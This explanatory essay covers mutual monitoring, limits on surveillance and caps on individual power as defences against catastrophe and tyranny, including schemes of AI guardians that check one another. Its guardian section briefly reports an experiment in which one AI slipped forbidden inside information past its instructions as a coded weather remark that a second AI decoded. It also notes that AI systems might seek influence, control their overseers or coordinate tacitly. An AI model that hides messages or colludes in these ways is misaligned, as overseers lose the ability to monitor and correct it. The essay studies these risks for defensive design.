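# Restraining collusion and concentrated power through mutual monitoring, provable limits on surveillance and limits on individual power

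## Why would parties monitor one another and limit each other's power?

Under mutual monitoring, the people, firms, states or AI systems bound by a rule also watch whether the others keep it. Writers on catastrophic risk are interested in it as a way to prevent disasters without giving any one guardian the power to prevent them alone. All parties watch one another, many act together against anyone who breaks a rule, and none may grow strong enough to defeat the rest. Much of this is old. Constitutions divide power among offices that check one another, and arms-control treaties let rivals inspect each other's sites. The newer worry behind it is that technology may put mass destruction within reach of small groups while making total surveillance cheap for whoever tries to stop them.

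### Many small threats or one large one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave that worry its best-known form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he imagines that making a nuclear bomb takes only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, instead of several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. No government could confiscate all the glass or keep the secret for long. Among billions of people, there would plausibly be a few hundred willing to destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happens.

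The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

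- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary as widely as they do among humans now. Many actors follow their own interest, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

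Cheap bombs are only one way for things to go wrong under these conditions. If nuclear technology had let whichever superpower struck first survive almost unharmed, mutual fear might have been enough to start a war, even without fanatics. Things could also go wrong if millions of people each did slight damage for ordinary gain, such as by emitting greenhouse gases in a world where the climate was several times more sensitive to them.

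Bostrom considers four ways to reduce the risk. He regards stopping technological development altogether as unrealistic and catastrophic in itself. He also expects little from changing people's motives. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to cause mass destruction, would cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the number of such people a future weapon would require is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. His remedies are the other two, preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing is the capacity to stop, with extremely high reliability, any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act. Global governance is the capacity to make states cooperate on the gravest matters even when they have strong reasons not to. Some dangers require both, since a pandemic that kills billions elsewhere could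 start in one state that declined to police its own residents.

He is frank about what the policing might look like. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, algorithms classify what the wearer is doing, and officers in monitoring stations review whatever looks suspicious. He calculates that covering the whole world, at about $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The system would have to be in place before the emergency, because there might be only hours or days of warning.

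Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) describes a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such capabilities are extremely unlikely to arise even if governance stays as it is. He regards the two as ends of a continuum. He also gives an example of why the absence of black balls so far is weak evidence of safety. On a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of thinly coated magnesium, nobody would ever have seen a fire, and the idea of one would seem absurd until chemists understood magnesium well. After that, a little oxygen and one intense spark would burn everything. The example does not show that Earth has an equivalent.

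Stronger policing and governance create a danger of the same size, as Bostrom himself acknowledges. A world government would be a "single point of failure", and if a pernicious ideology or interest group captured it, the incumbents might never permit an alternative. Even a surveillance system on standby risks what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He mostly leaves these downsides aside, so he gives a reason for stronger policing and governance but explicitly does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

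The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* describes the two dangers as traps. One is "small kills all", the spread of destructive technology to ever smaller groups. The other is "civilization suicide", the danger posed by a world authority. Such an authority would consist of individuals, so malicious individuals would still exist, and some of them might now act with the authority's reach. People compete harder for greater power, and there is little reason to expect only the well-meaning to compete. Honest officials who reached the top could still be extorted. The transition is also dangerous, because a nuclear state that expects a global takeover has a motive to strike first. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, the worst outcome is a global tyranny from which there may be no escape. People could no longer leave for a better-governed country.

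These arguments apply most strongly to a centralized world state, but global governance need not take that form. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that global institutions would reduce wars and arms races between great powers and help states share the cost of common protections. Their term for such institutions covers everything from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a world state with a monopoly on force, and they treat these as quite similar for reducing extinction risk. They may be, but they are very different when the aim is to avoid tyranny. The design Jebari and Adler take from the political scientist Daniel Deudney is interesting here because it would place weapons of mass destruction under controls that require several separate authorities to agree, without merging those authorities into one state.

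Refusing to build a world authority does not guarantee that none appears. A country or coalition much more powerful than the rest of the world combined could become a de facto world government, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let its leaders rely on far fewer supporters. Surveillance would help such leaders stay in power, but it could also help others catch bioterrorists or a group plotting a coup, so abolishing it is not obviously the safe choice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that neither concentrated nor widely diffused AI capability is automatically safe. It adds that any account of how concentrated power leads to catastrophe has to explain why the available means of correction fail. The risk therefore depends more on whether anyone else can still correct the powerful party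 than on how much that party can do.

### Madison's problem

James Madison faced a smaller version of this problem in *Federalist 51* (1788), where he defended the proposed constitution of the United States. When people govern other people, he argued, the government must be able to control the governed, and the next step is to "oblige it to control itself". He considered elections the main control on government, but thought experience had shown that "auxiliary precautions" were also needed.

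His precautions lie in how government offices are arranged. Members of each department should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others, and should not depend on the other departments for their pay. Each department should have both the legal means and the personal motives to resist encroachment, so that one official's ambition counteracts another's. He admits that the departments cannot have equal powers of self-defence, because the legislature predominates in a republic, so he would split the legislature in two. Dividing power between state and federal governments adds further protection.

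Madison then considers how to protect a minority if a majority unites against it. One method is a power independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler. He calls this precarious, since the ruler may side with the majority or turn on everybody. He prefers a society with so many separate interests that an unjust majority is unlikely to form. This is very nearly the choice described above, with a hereditary ruler in place of the global guardian.

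The analogy only stretches so far. Madison's departments belong to one state and answer, directly or indirectly, to one people. Nuclear powers and AI companies have no common electorate, so his auxiliary precautions would have to do the work that he gave mainly to elections. Still, his essay suggests how to break the problem up. An arrangement without a trusted guardian has four tasks:

1. Detect violations of the shared rules.
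2. Act on them together.
3. Keep each party weak enough for the others to stop it.
4. Keep the monitors and enforcers honest.

Bostrom's two remedies concentrate on detecting and acting, and the objections to them concern the remaining tasks on the list. He does outline an answer to the problem of honesty, which he calls "structured transparency": several independent stakeholders must consent before a surveillance system operates, and each decision-maker sees only the information the task legitimately requires. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists the design of surveillance with minimal risk of abuse as an open question, and suggests using AI monitors and wiping their memories afterwards. The Foresight Institute wants the tasks to be carried out together by a "multipolar active shield", a defence network whose mutually suspicious parts watch one another.

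### Five villages on a river

A small example shows how the tasks depend on each other. Five villages irrigate their fields from one river, each through its own sluice, and agree to take equal shares of water. A village that opens its sluice wider than agreed gains 3 sacks of grain that season, and each of the other four loses 1. If *n* villages over-draw, each of them ends up with 4 − *n* sacks more than if every village had kept to its share, and each of the others loses *n*.

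| Villages that over-draw | Result for each of them | Result for each village that keeps its share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3 | −1 |
| 2 | +2 | −2 |
| 3 | +1 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 |
| 5 | −1 | – |

A village is 3 sacks better off if it over-draws, whatever the others do. So if there is only one season, all five over-draw, and each ends up one sack poorer than if all had kept the agreement. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. A village that went back to its share alone would fall from −1 to −4 sacks.

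Repeated interaction changes the villages' incentives. Suppose they expect to share the river indefinitely, and each keeps to its share until one over-draws, after which they all over-draw for ever. A village that cheats now gains 3 sacks once but loses 1 sack in every later season. Let *d* be the weight that its people put on next season's grain relative to this season's. The later losses are then worth *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*), so cheating brings no net gain if this sum is at least 3, which requires *d* to be at least 3/4. Villages that care enough about the future can therefore keep the agreement without a ruler. But they can also get stuck over-drawing for ever, because that is still an equilibrium.

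This assumes that the villages notice the cheating, but a low river may just mean a dry year. If they detect an over-draw with probability *p*, the cheat's expected loss falls to *p* × *d*/(1 − *d*). With *d* at 0.9, the later losses add up to 9 sacks, so the villages need to catch at least one violation in three. They might monitor withdrawals by putting a gauge on each sluice for a neighbour to read.

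Monitoring establishes who broke the rule, but someone still has to enforce it. The consequence assumed so far is that every village over-draws, which hurts the innocent as much as the guilty. It would be better for the other villages to shut the offender's sluice. Suppose each village can send ten people and the larger party prevails. Two villages are then enough to stop one, so each of the four has a reason to stay in its fields and let others go. This is free riding, which means enjoying the benefit of a common effort while leaving the effort to others. If three of the four reason this way, the sluice stays open. States do the same when they leave the cost of cutting emissions to others. Nielsen makes a parallel point about safety in general, arguing that markets undersupply it because so much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it.

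Threats of later loss fail against two kinds of village. The first is a village whose people do not care about later harvests, like the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom notes that for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence is inadequate here even if every perpetrator is certain to get caught, so the other villages have to stop this one before it opens its sluice. The second is a village that can send sixty people. Four neighbours with ten people each cannot close its sluice, however accurate their gauges are, but it can close theirs. The agreement held only because the others could make a violator worse off, and they cannot do that to this village. The parties therefore need a limit on individual power, which caps the share of force or other resources that any one of them may control.

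Suppose the five villages are equal again, and three of them secretly agree to over-draw while holding the other two to their shares. This is collusion, meaning secret or tacit cooperation, at the expense of others, among parties who are supposed to act independently or check one another. (The open agreement among all five is also cooperation, but no village gains from it at another's expense.) As the table shows, each colluding village gains 1 sack and each of the other two loses 3. If the two victims march, they have twenty people against thirty. They would be in the same position against a single village that had absorbed two of its neighbours, which would also have thirty people to send, gain 3 sacks in all, and leave each remaining village 3 sacks down. Because colluding parties act as one larger party, a rule that no village may send more than ten people doesn't stop three villages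 from sending ten each. Madison had the same problem in mind when he worried about the "combination of a majority" after he had already divided the government.

Corrupting the monitoring takes fewer conspirators than defeating the enforcement. Suppose the upstream village over-draws and gives 2 of its 3 extra sacks to the neighbour who reads its gauge. The neighbour lost 1 sack to the over-draw, so both villages end up 1 sack ahead. The other three are each 1 sack behind and blame the weather. They don't act against the upstream village because nobody reports the over-draw. With three readers, each would need more than 1 sack to stay quiet, so the bribes would take more than the extra grain. With a single reader, however, the expectation of future dealings that helps the five villages keep their agreement can also sustain the bribe for years. The neighbour can report next season's over-draw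 if the payments stop, and the upstream village will stop paying if the neighbour reports honestly.

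## What complete schemes have been proposed?

### Letting everyone see everything

The upstream village could bribe the neighbour who read its gauge because nobody else read it. The simplest remedy is to let everyone read every gauge. The physicist and novelist David Brin proposes something close to this for whole societies in *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his book *The Transparent Society* (1998). He calls it reciprocal transparency.

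He imagines two cities where tiny cameras cover the streets and street crime has almost vanished. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, anyone can view any camera on a wristwatch screen. Homes there remain private, but citizens can watch arrests being processed at police headquarters and even see into the camera control room. An officer who arrests a teenage shoplifter takes care over the suspect's rights because she knows that strangers may be watching.

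In this scheme everyone watches, but the police and courts still do most of the enforcing. Citizens restrain them by exposing abuses, suing and demanding changes. Brin argues for putting "choke-chain limits" on what the state does rather than on what it sees, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Snooping vs. privacy*, which he wrote after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance.

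Brin thinks a ban on surveillance technology would fail because the rich, the police and a skilled elite would keep using it in secret. In a 2013 essay for Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling writes that it is hard to see how anyone could suppress other people's surveillance without using surveillance. According to Kling, Brin also argues against barring only the government from surveillance, because a weak government invites a dictator to claim new powers in the next emergency, as in France after 1788 or Germany in 1933.

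The evidence is uneven. Brin cites the English town of King's Lynn, where crime in and near areas covered by sixty cameras reportedly fell to one seventieth of its former level. But the footage went to police headquarters, so the drop is at most evidence that his first city would be safe. He supports the claim that people behave better when everyone can see everyone with an analogy. Diners in a crowded restaurant could stare at their neighbours or eavesdrop on them, but they mostly don't, because someone would catch them.

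Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, objects mainly that citizens and police, unlike diners, are not roughly equal in power (*The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, 2008). A police officer who sees your identity card can search databases for your name, open a record on you or put you on a watch list. Seeing the officer's card gives you no comparable power. Schneier suggests thinking of existing power as the exponent in an equation for the value of new information, so people who already have more power gain more from what they learn.

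He gives no numbers, but suppose that 10 units of information are worth 10¹ = 10 to a citizen and 10² = 100 to the police. If each side discloses 10 units to the other, the police gain 90 more than the citizen. If only the citizen discloses, the police gain 100 more. If neither does, neither gains anything. On these numbers, mutual disclosure is slightly better for the citizen than one-way surveillance and much worse than privacy, so whether it helps the citizen depends on which of the two would otherwise happen. Brin expects one-way surveillance, because he thinks cameras will spread regardless of the law. Schneier thinks society can still choose. He would force openness on government, because that narrows the gap in power, and oppose forcing it on ordinary people, because that widens the gap.

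Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* replies that elites would control the definition of "elite" and exploit every exception. He also disputes that the exponents are fixed, because citizens can pool their influence in non-governmental organisations and set elites against each other, such as regulators against business magnates. He concedes that this works imperfectly and that elites keep rediscovering "tricks of secret collusion".

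A case that Schneier describes gives some support to both sides. New York police arrested a seventeen-year-old, Erik Crespo, over a shooting in 2005. A detective later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective was charged with perjury. The recording helped a weak party against a strong one, but only because a court could act against the detective.

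Equal access may not give equal visibility. The Foresight Institute points out that analysing information takes some parties more resources than others, so those who are better at it would gain a lasting advantage from the same pictures. Brin admits that his two cities may be "a gross oversimplification". He leaves open whether convicted criminals should have access to the cameras and whether anyone may search a crowd for a particular face. He wants to open up information gradually and evenly, so that no side gains an advantage during the transition.

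### Sensors that report only violations

Brin's scheme also leaves a gap in the defence against mass destruction, because someone could build a weapon at home. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson take this problem seriously in their book *Gaming the Future*, which describes the Foresight Institute's multipolar active shield. Nuclear weapons are relatively easy to monitor, since hardly anyone has a private reason to trade in uranium. Biotechnology and future nanotechnology are harder to monitor because they work at the scale of molecules, often with general-purpose equipment in small laboratories. A small building could produce many weapons, so homes might not remain exempt from surveillance. The three writers are appalled by how much surveillance this implies and think people should do what they can to fight it. They intend their design for the case where that fight fails.

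A network of sensors collects encrypted data on the use of dangerous technologies. Automated agents analyse the data, and people learn nothing from it unless it meets criteria that the parties agreed in advance. The model is a bomb-sniffing dog, an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. The dog reacts if a bag contains explosives and reveals nothing else about the contents.

The Foresight Institute wants many people, rather than a central agency, to choose the criteria in the open. It also suggests that designers could simulate some technologies, particularly nanotechnology, well before anyone can build them, which would leave time to work out which uses to watch for.

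If the sensors detect an attack, robots would stop it. Each party would run its own part of the shield under open-source rules that the others can inspect. The parties would simulate and test the rules together, then all deploy at once. If one part used force illegitimately, the rest would combine to shut it down. The proposal also includes a recorder in every machine that can kill people, with the footage made public after a delay. The delay could be twenty years at first, to establish the principle, and be negotiated down later.

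Encryption, mutual suspicion and superior force therefore all limit the watchers. As with the villages, force stops working as a limit if one part grows too powerful or enough parts conspire. The Foresight Institute compares the design to a blockchain, a shared record that many computers copy and check, so that corruptible participants can keep an incorruptible ledger. The comparison is imperfect because any participant can recompute the ledger, but nobody can recompute what happened in a laboratory from a false sensor reading. The authors acknowledge this as the "Oracle Problem", meaning that an automated rule is only as good as the evidence it receives about the physical world.

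They make several other concessions, and some are serious:

- The other parts can see when one part attacks somebody. They cannot easily see when it leaks private information, because the whole system is designed to keep that information hidden.
- Like a move towards world government, one state's plan to deploy first could provoke a rival to attack. The authors have "no simple answer" to this.
- A balanced arrangement would require the United States and China to give up considerable military power. Whichever of them could build a shield with privacy protections could also build one without.
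- The shield might turn out to be a permanent military takeover. The authors accept the risk because they expect the alternative to be surveillance and robotic enforcement with no internal controls at all.

The third concession has a precedent. William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), tried to build a surveillance system called ThinThread that would decrypt data about a person only after a judge found probable cause to suspect a link to serious crime. According to the Foresight Institute, the agency cancelled it and eventually used a system without those protections. A workable design for restrained surveillance isn't enough if its intended operator prefers a system without restraints.

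Nielsen starts by asking what people would want a surveillance system to guarantee. His goal is "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while protecting liberties at least as well as they are protected today, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology. He offers it as a counterpoint to work on provably safe AI, which he thinks helps only if good actors build the most powerful systems.

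Nielsen uses "provably" to mean with very strong guarantees, based on mathematical proofs where they apply and strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He considers it impossible to prove a claim about the real world mathematically. For example, a proof might establish that a protocol reveals only one permitted fact, but not that nobody has hidden a second camera in the room.

He gives no design and doesn't settle who would watch or enforce, but he identifies three ways to limit the watchers: outside oversight, dividing the work among actors with different motives, and competition. He thinks existing surveillance systems neglect all three, which he finds encouraging because it suggests that easy improvements remain. But he also describes surveillance as much more of a natural monopoly than computation, and it isn't obvious how competition would work in one.

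Nielsen is optimistic partly because Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA hold far more information about people than the East German secret police did, yet seem to him to have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. He explicitly does not recommend them as models. Their record is also hard to interpret, because some abuses would stay hidden and because Apple, as he says, has no power of life and death over him. His system would have to suppress catastrophic threats, so someone in it would need powers of coercion that Apple lacks. He remains extremely hesitant about surveillance on this scale and suspects there are other solutions. He is also uneasy that technical solutions in general shift power towards the people who understand the technology.

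### AI systems as guardians

*Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, proposes a framework in which AI systems with different goals hold each other in check. The framework is modeled on the US Constitution, which in the chapter's account gave each official the least power needed for the job and accepted some inefficiency in exchange for safety. Each AI system would be a small player among many, so it would have an interest in upholding the rules that let it benefit from the others' work. The argument depends on each system being small, because a system that could take what it wanted would have much less reason to uphold the rules.

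The Foresight Institute also concedes that AI systems can already communicate in ways people miss. In one experiment, de Witt and colleagues gave an AI system damaging inside information about Microsoft and forbade it to reveal this, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When someone asked it about investing in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI system recognised the hidden warning.

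A more specific version of the idea uses several AI guardians of similar ability, trained separately by different organisations with different architectures and methods. The guardians would audit one another and scrutinise any that broke the rules, and significant actions would require several of them to agree. No guardian would need perfect values, as long as they didn't all go wrong together.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that proviso. Suppose there are five guardians, each has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, and it takes three to do serious harm. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least three go wrong is a little under 1 per cent, far lower than the risk of trusting any one of them. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that all five share, perhaps because their developers used similar data, the risk rises to nearly 6 per cent.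 Almost all of that risk comes from the shared flaw, so adding more guardians would barely help.

Separate training may not make failures independent. Systems with different final goals could all still find it useful to preserve themselves, gain influence and control whoever oversees them. They could also coordinate without exchanging messages, by responding to the same economic signals or to predictable human reactions. When guardians disagree, people would presumably have to decide between them, and the most persuasive guardian might not be the honest one. Guardians that can shut each other down may do so by mistake, or because they expect to be attacked first.

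Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) gives the guardian's role to a single AI system in each place, in a distant future in which people settle other stars. The paper develops a passing suggestion from a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends a course for AI development. Axios' *First look* (July 2026) reported that the recommendation was to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. "Nightwatchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that does little more than protect people and property and enforce contracts.

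The scheme is designed this way because of the distances involved. If an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, nearby galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years, and each would probably prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others. Forethought worries about three kinds of harm that one rogue star system could do. It might waste vast resources in a race to claim territory, create suffering on an astronomical scale, or destroy the universe by triggering "vacuum decay", a speculative process in which a bubble expands at the speed of light and destroys all particles in its path. Forethought hopes that physics rules out vacuum decay, but if it doesn't, punishing the culprit afterwards is useless. Forethought also argues that with enough star systems, even a tiny chance of failure in each makes a failure somewhere practically certain.

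Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent nightwatchman. It would watch the colony's industry, computing and new AI systems, and keep a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone there, meaning nobody could stop it. It would block prohibited activities and prevent further probes from leaving without a copy of itself. It could also enforce contracts between distant parties who wanted this service, and perhaps collect taxes for public goods. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves.

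The nightwatchmen are limited almost entirely by their design. The authors want them to enforce a narrow universal code, which legitimate authorities could update, for example after a vote. They think provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits will probably become possible, and cite work on structured transparency as a sketch of the idea. The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other, but then nobody would be left to prevent astronomical suffering.

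Forethought says the main drawback is lock-in. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could block moral and social progress indefinitely, but rogue actors will find a way around a code that is too narrow, or rewrite one that is too easy to change. Forethought would therefore decide on a final version, if there is one, only after careful reflection. Surveillance would also have to be fairly extensive, possibly covering every large industrial facility, which some people would consider incompatible with freedom or privacy.

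The other large worry is a bug. If all the nightwatchmen are identical, one bug could affect every colony at once, but if their designs differ, it is more likely that at least one is defective and lets its star system endanger the rest. If five designs each have a 10 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, as with the five guardians, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single design used everywhere. Diversity helped the guardians because three had to fail together, whereas here one failure may be enough. Diversity therefore helps against harms that stay local but makes things worse for harms that spread.

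The authors say they "would probably oppose" the proposal without a guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. They would not trust any current government with such power.

This guarantee deserves the weight the proposal gives it, because the proposal does the opposite of limiting individual power. Each nightwatchman is designed to be stronger than everyone around it combined. The others are light years away and could not intervene in time, which is why a local one was needed. If a nightwatchman refused an update after a legitimate vote, the voters could not force it to accept. The case for accepting this risk is strongest where help is millions of years away and a single failure could be final. On Earth, other parties can often respond within hours or days, so the argument from distance is much weaker.

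### What the schemes leave open

| Scheme | Who watches | Who enforces | What limits the watchers | What proponents concede, or critics object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal transparency | Everyone | Police and courts, under pressure from citizens | Citizens can watch officials too | Elites keep finding ways to collude |
| Multipolar active shields | Encrypted sensors that many parties run | The parties' robots, acting together | Encryption, mutual monitoring and combined force | Leaks are hard to detect, and deployment could provoke a first strike |
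| Provably beneficial surveillance | Not settled | Not settled | Outside oversight, divided work and competition | There is no design yet, and technologists may gain power |
| Separately trained AI guardians | The guardians, including over each other | Several guardians in agreement | Independent training and the need for agreement | Guardians may share flaws or coordinate |
| Nightwatchman | One AI system in each star system | The same AI system | A narrow code and guarantees about its design | Lock-in, shared bugs and loss of privacy |

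The shields and the guardians both rely on a coalition that can defeat any single member. The argument for the guardians is that a catastrophe would require more than half of them to go wrong together, but this assumes that they have similar abilities. The shield proposal does not specify how many members would have to conspire to defeat the rest, and neither proposal specifies how strong one member can become before the others cannot stop it. Theory can help with both questions. It is also unclear whether any members would join the coalition when it was needed. Forethought expects each galaxy to leave punishment to its neighbours, and the parts of a shield could do the same, so it matters how people and states have behaved when enforcement required sacrifices from them.

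Other questions are more technical. Someone has to show that a monitor can check a rule without learning more than it should, and that outsiders can catch a monitor that learns too much. For AI guardians, the most important unknown is whether separately trained systems fail independently and report one another. Experiments can begin to test this.

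## How powerful can one party be before the others cannot stop it?

A village that can send sixty people to the river is safe from four neighbours that can send ten each, because it has 60 per cent of the force in the valley. But a village can be too powerful for its neighbours to stop with much less than half the force, because some neighbours stay at home and because defending a sluice is easier than capturing one.

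A simple inequality shows how much these two things matter. It is illustrative arithmetic and not an established law of conflict. Let *s* be one party's share of all the power that counts in a dispute, so that the others hold 1 − *s* between them. Let *p* be the fraction of their power that the others actually use against it. Let *r* be the advantage of defence, meaning how many units of attacking power one unit of defending power can hold off. The others can stop the party if

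*p*(1 − *s*) > *r* × *s*

which is the same as saying that *s* must be below *p*/(*p* + *r*).

| Fraction of the others' power used (*p*) | Advantage of defence (*r*) | One party's share must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 14% |
| 0.5, and five parties may collude | 3 | 3% each |

In the last row, the five colluders act as one party, so together they must stay below 14.3 per cent of total power, or a little under 2.9 per cent each. This requires at least 36 equal parties, compared with the world's nine nuclear-armed states. With 36 parties holding one unit of power each, the five colluders defend with the equivalent of 15 units, and half of the other 31 parties' power is 15.5 units.

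The advantage of defence also protects the others. If the party attacks them and they again use half of their power, it can win only if *s* exceeds *r* × *p*(1 − *s*), which at *r* = 3 means a share above 60 per cent. Between 14 and 60 per cent, neither side can defeat the other, so the party can break rules on its own territory but cannot take anyone else's. That stalemate might be tolerable if the worry is tyranny over the neighbours, but it doesn't help if the party is building an engineered pathogen at home, which it could use without conquering anyone. A limit meant to prevent catastrophes therefore has to be stricter than one meant only to prevent conquest.

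The value of *r* is unstable. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who ask whether one superintelligent AI system or several would end up shaping the future, give an example from cybersecurity. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different flaws, in which case the attack succeeds. A defender with enough resources to find nearly all the flaws is much safer.

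In one model, the first capable system prepares an attack, and a later one tries to finish its defences before the attack comes. The first wins if preparing the attack takes less time than the other's lag and defence time combined. If the lag is about 15 days, the attack takes 30 days to prepare and the defence takes 3, the later system is ready around day 18 and almost always survives. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes 6, it almost never does. The model assumes that the first system wants to attack, but the point about time holds for any rivals. A limit on each party's share does little to protect the others if one party can attack before they catch up.

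### Why the others may not act together

The hardest number to know in advance is *p*. People with the same grievances and the same resources may all resist or all stay quiet, so counting those who object to what the powerful party is doing is not enough to estimate it. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the policing of rulers as a coordination problem among citizens.

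His model has a leader and two citizens, A and B. The leader can take from both citizens, one or neither. An attempt fails only if both citizens challenge it, and anyone who challenges loses something whether or not the challenge works. In a version with specific payoffs, the leader's taking from A leaves A 6 units worse off but gains the leader only 3, because the rest is wasted. The leader then gives 1 of the 3 to B. If they play only once, B stays quiet because helping to stop the leader would mean losing the gift as well as what any challenger loses. A expects this and stays quiet too, so the leader succeeds even though A and B could have prevented it together.

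If the game repeats indefinitely, the citizens can deter the leader. Each citizen challenges every transgression as long as the other has always done so. If either lets one pass, both stop challenging for good, and the leader takes from both in every later round. B now has a reason to refuse the gift, because accepting 1 unit today leads to a loss of 6 in every later round. With these payoffs, the arrangement holds if the players give the next round more than a quarter of the weight they give the present one. The leader then never transgresses, so nobody has to resist. But permanent exploitation of A is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so two countries with the same distribution of power could have *p* at 1 in one and at 0 in the other.

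Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that when ordinary people do the punishing, they need a shared standard of what is punishable. This is a reason to prefer a crude public limit, such as "nobody may hold more than 10 per cent", to a subtle formula that fits the risk better. People can see when someone has crossed a crude limit, and can expect everyone else to see it too.

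The same logic applies to the ruler's own staff. Dragu and Polborn (2021), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, point out that rulers need administrators to carry out their decisions. Whether an administrator obeys an illegal order depends partly on what the other administrators will do and on whether anyone will punish those who obeyed after the ruler falls. Much of a ruler's power therefore depends on subordinates' obedience, and the ruler can lose it if enough of them refuse at once, unless automated forces have replaced them.

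Rulers know they depend on *p* staying low. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research on how dictators try to survive coups and revolutions. Dictators give loyalists jobs that require competence, and they restrict the media even though this makes the bureaucracy less efficient.

*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) tested Weingast's game on more than 500 students in the United States and Australia. When groups were reshuffled every round and could not exchange messages, leaders exploited somebody in 92.5 per cent of the later rounds. In groups that stayed together for all fifty rounds, the figure was 67.4 per cent. Repetition helped less than Weingast's solution would suggest, apparently because leaders also remember earlier rounds. In nine of the eight-round groups where the leader mostly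 kept exploiting someone, the favoured citizen alone had resisted in the first round. In eight of those nine, the leader made that citizen the next victim.

When the experimenters reshuffled the citizens' labels so that leaders could not tell who had resisted, joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent in the eight-round groups. Letting citizens privately signal what they intended to do also raised resistance, and exploitation in the fifty-round groups fell below 45 per cent. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent when free-form messages replaced more restricted ones. In another experiment by Cason and Mui, the rates of resistance and exploitation stayed the same when small groups made each decision instead of individuals.

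These students typically earned a few tens of dollars, while real resisters may lose their lives, so the percentages are no guide to real values of *p*, though the pattern is more useful. A surveillance system that lets the strongest party see who is talking to whom could lower *p* even if it measures everyone's share perfectly.

### Coalitions that survive their own victory

If the weaker parties work together to remove the strongest, they may then turn on each other, so a party that expects to be removed next has a reason not to join in. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model this in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). They assume that nobody can make binding promises, that any coalition with more than half of the power can expel the rest, and that expelled parties cannot return. A coalition is self-enforcing if no part of it could expel the others and then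 hold together itself.

Suppose four parties have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The total is 22, so a coalition needs more than 11 to remove a party. The three weaker parties have 12 between them and can remove the strongest. Any two of them would then have enough power to remove the third, but the weaker of the two would be at risk afterwards. For example, if the parties with 4 and 5 removed the party with 3, the party with 5 would hold more than half of the remaining 9 and could remove the party with 4. The party with 4 foresees this and refuses. The weaker member of every other pair is in the same position, so the three stay together. None of them would side with the party with 10 against the others either, because it would hold a majority in any smaller coalition that included it.

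If the strongest party's power rises from 10 to 13, the total becomes 25, and that party has more than half and rules alone. The other three are exactly as strong and as united as before.

In the model, a strong party also has a reason to accept a limit on its power. Members of the winning coalition divide the gains in proportion to their power, so they prefer the weakest coalition that can win and hold together. If the party with 10 could cut its power to 3.5 before anyone moved, the parties with 3, 3.5 and 4 would form that coalition and exclude the party with 5. Giving up power saves the strongest party only if the others believe that it cannot rearm.

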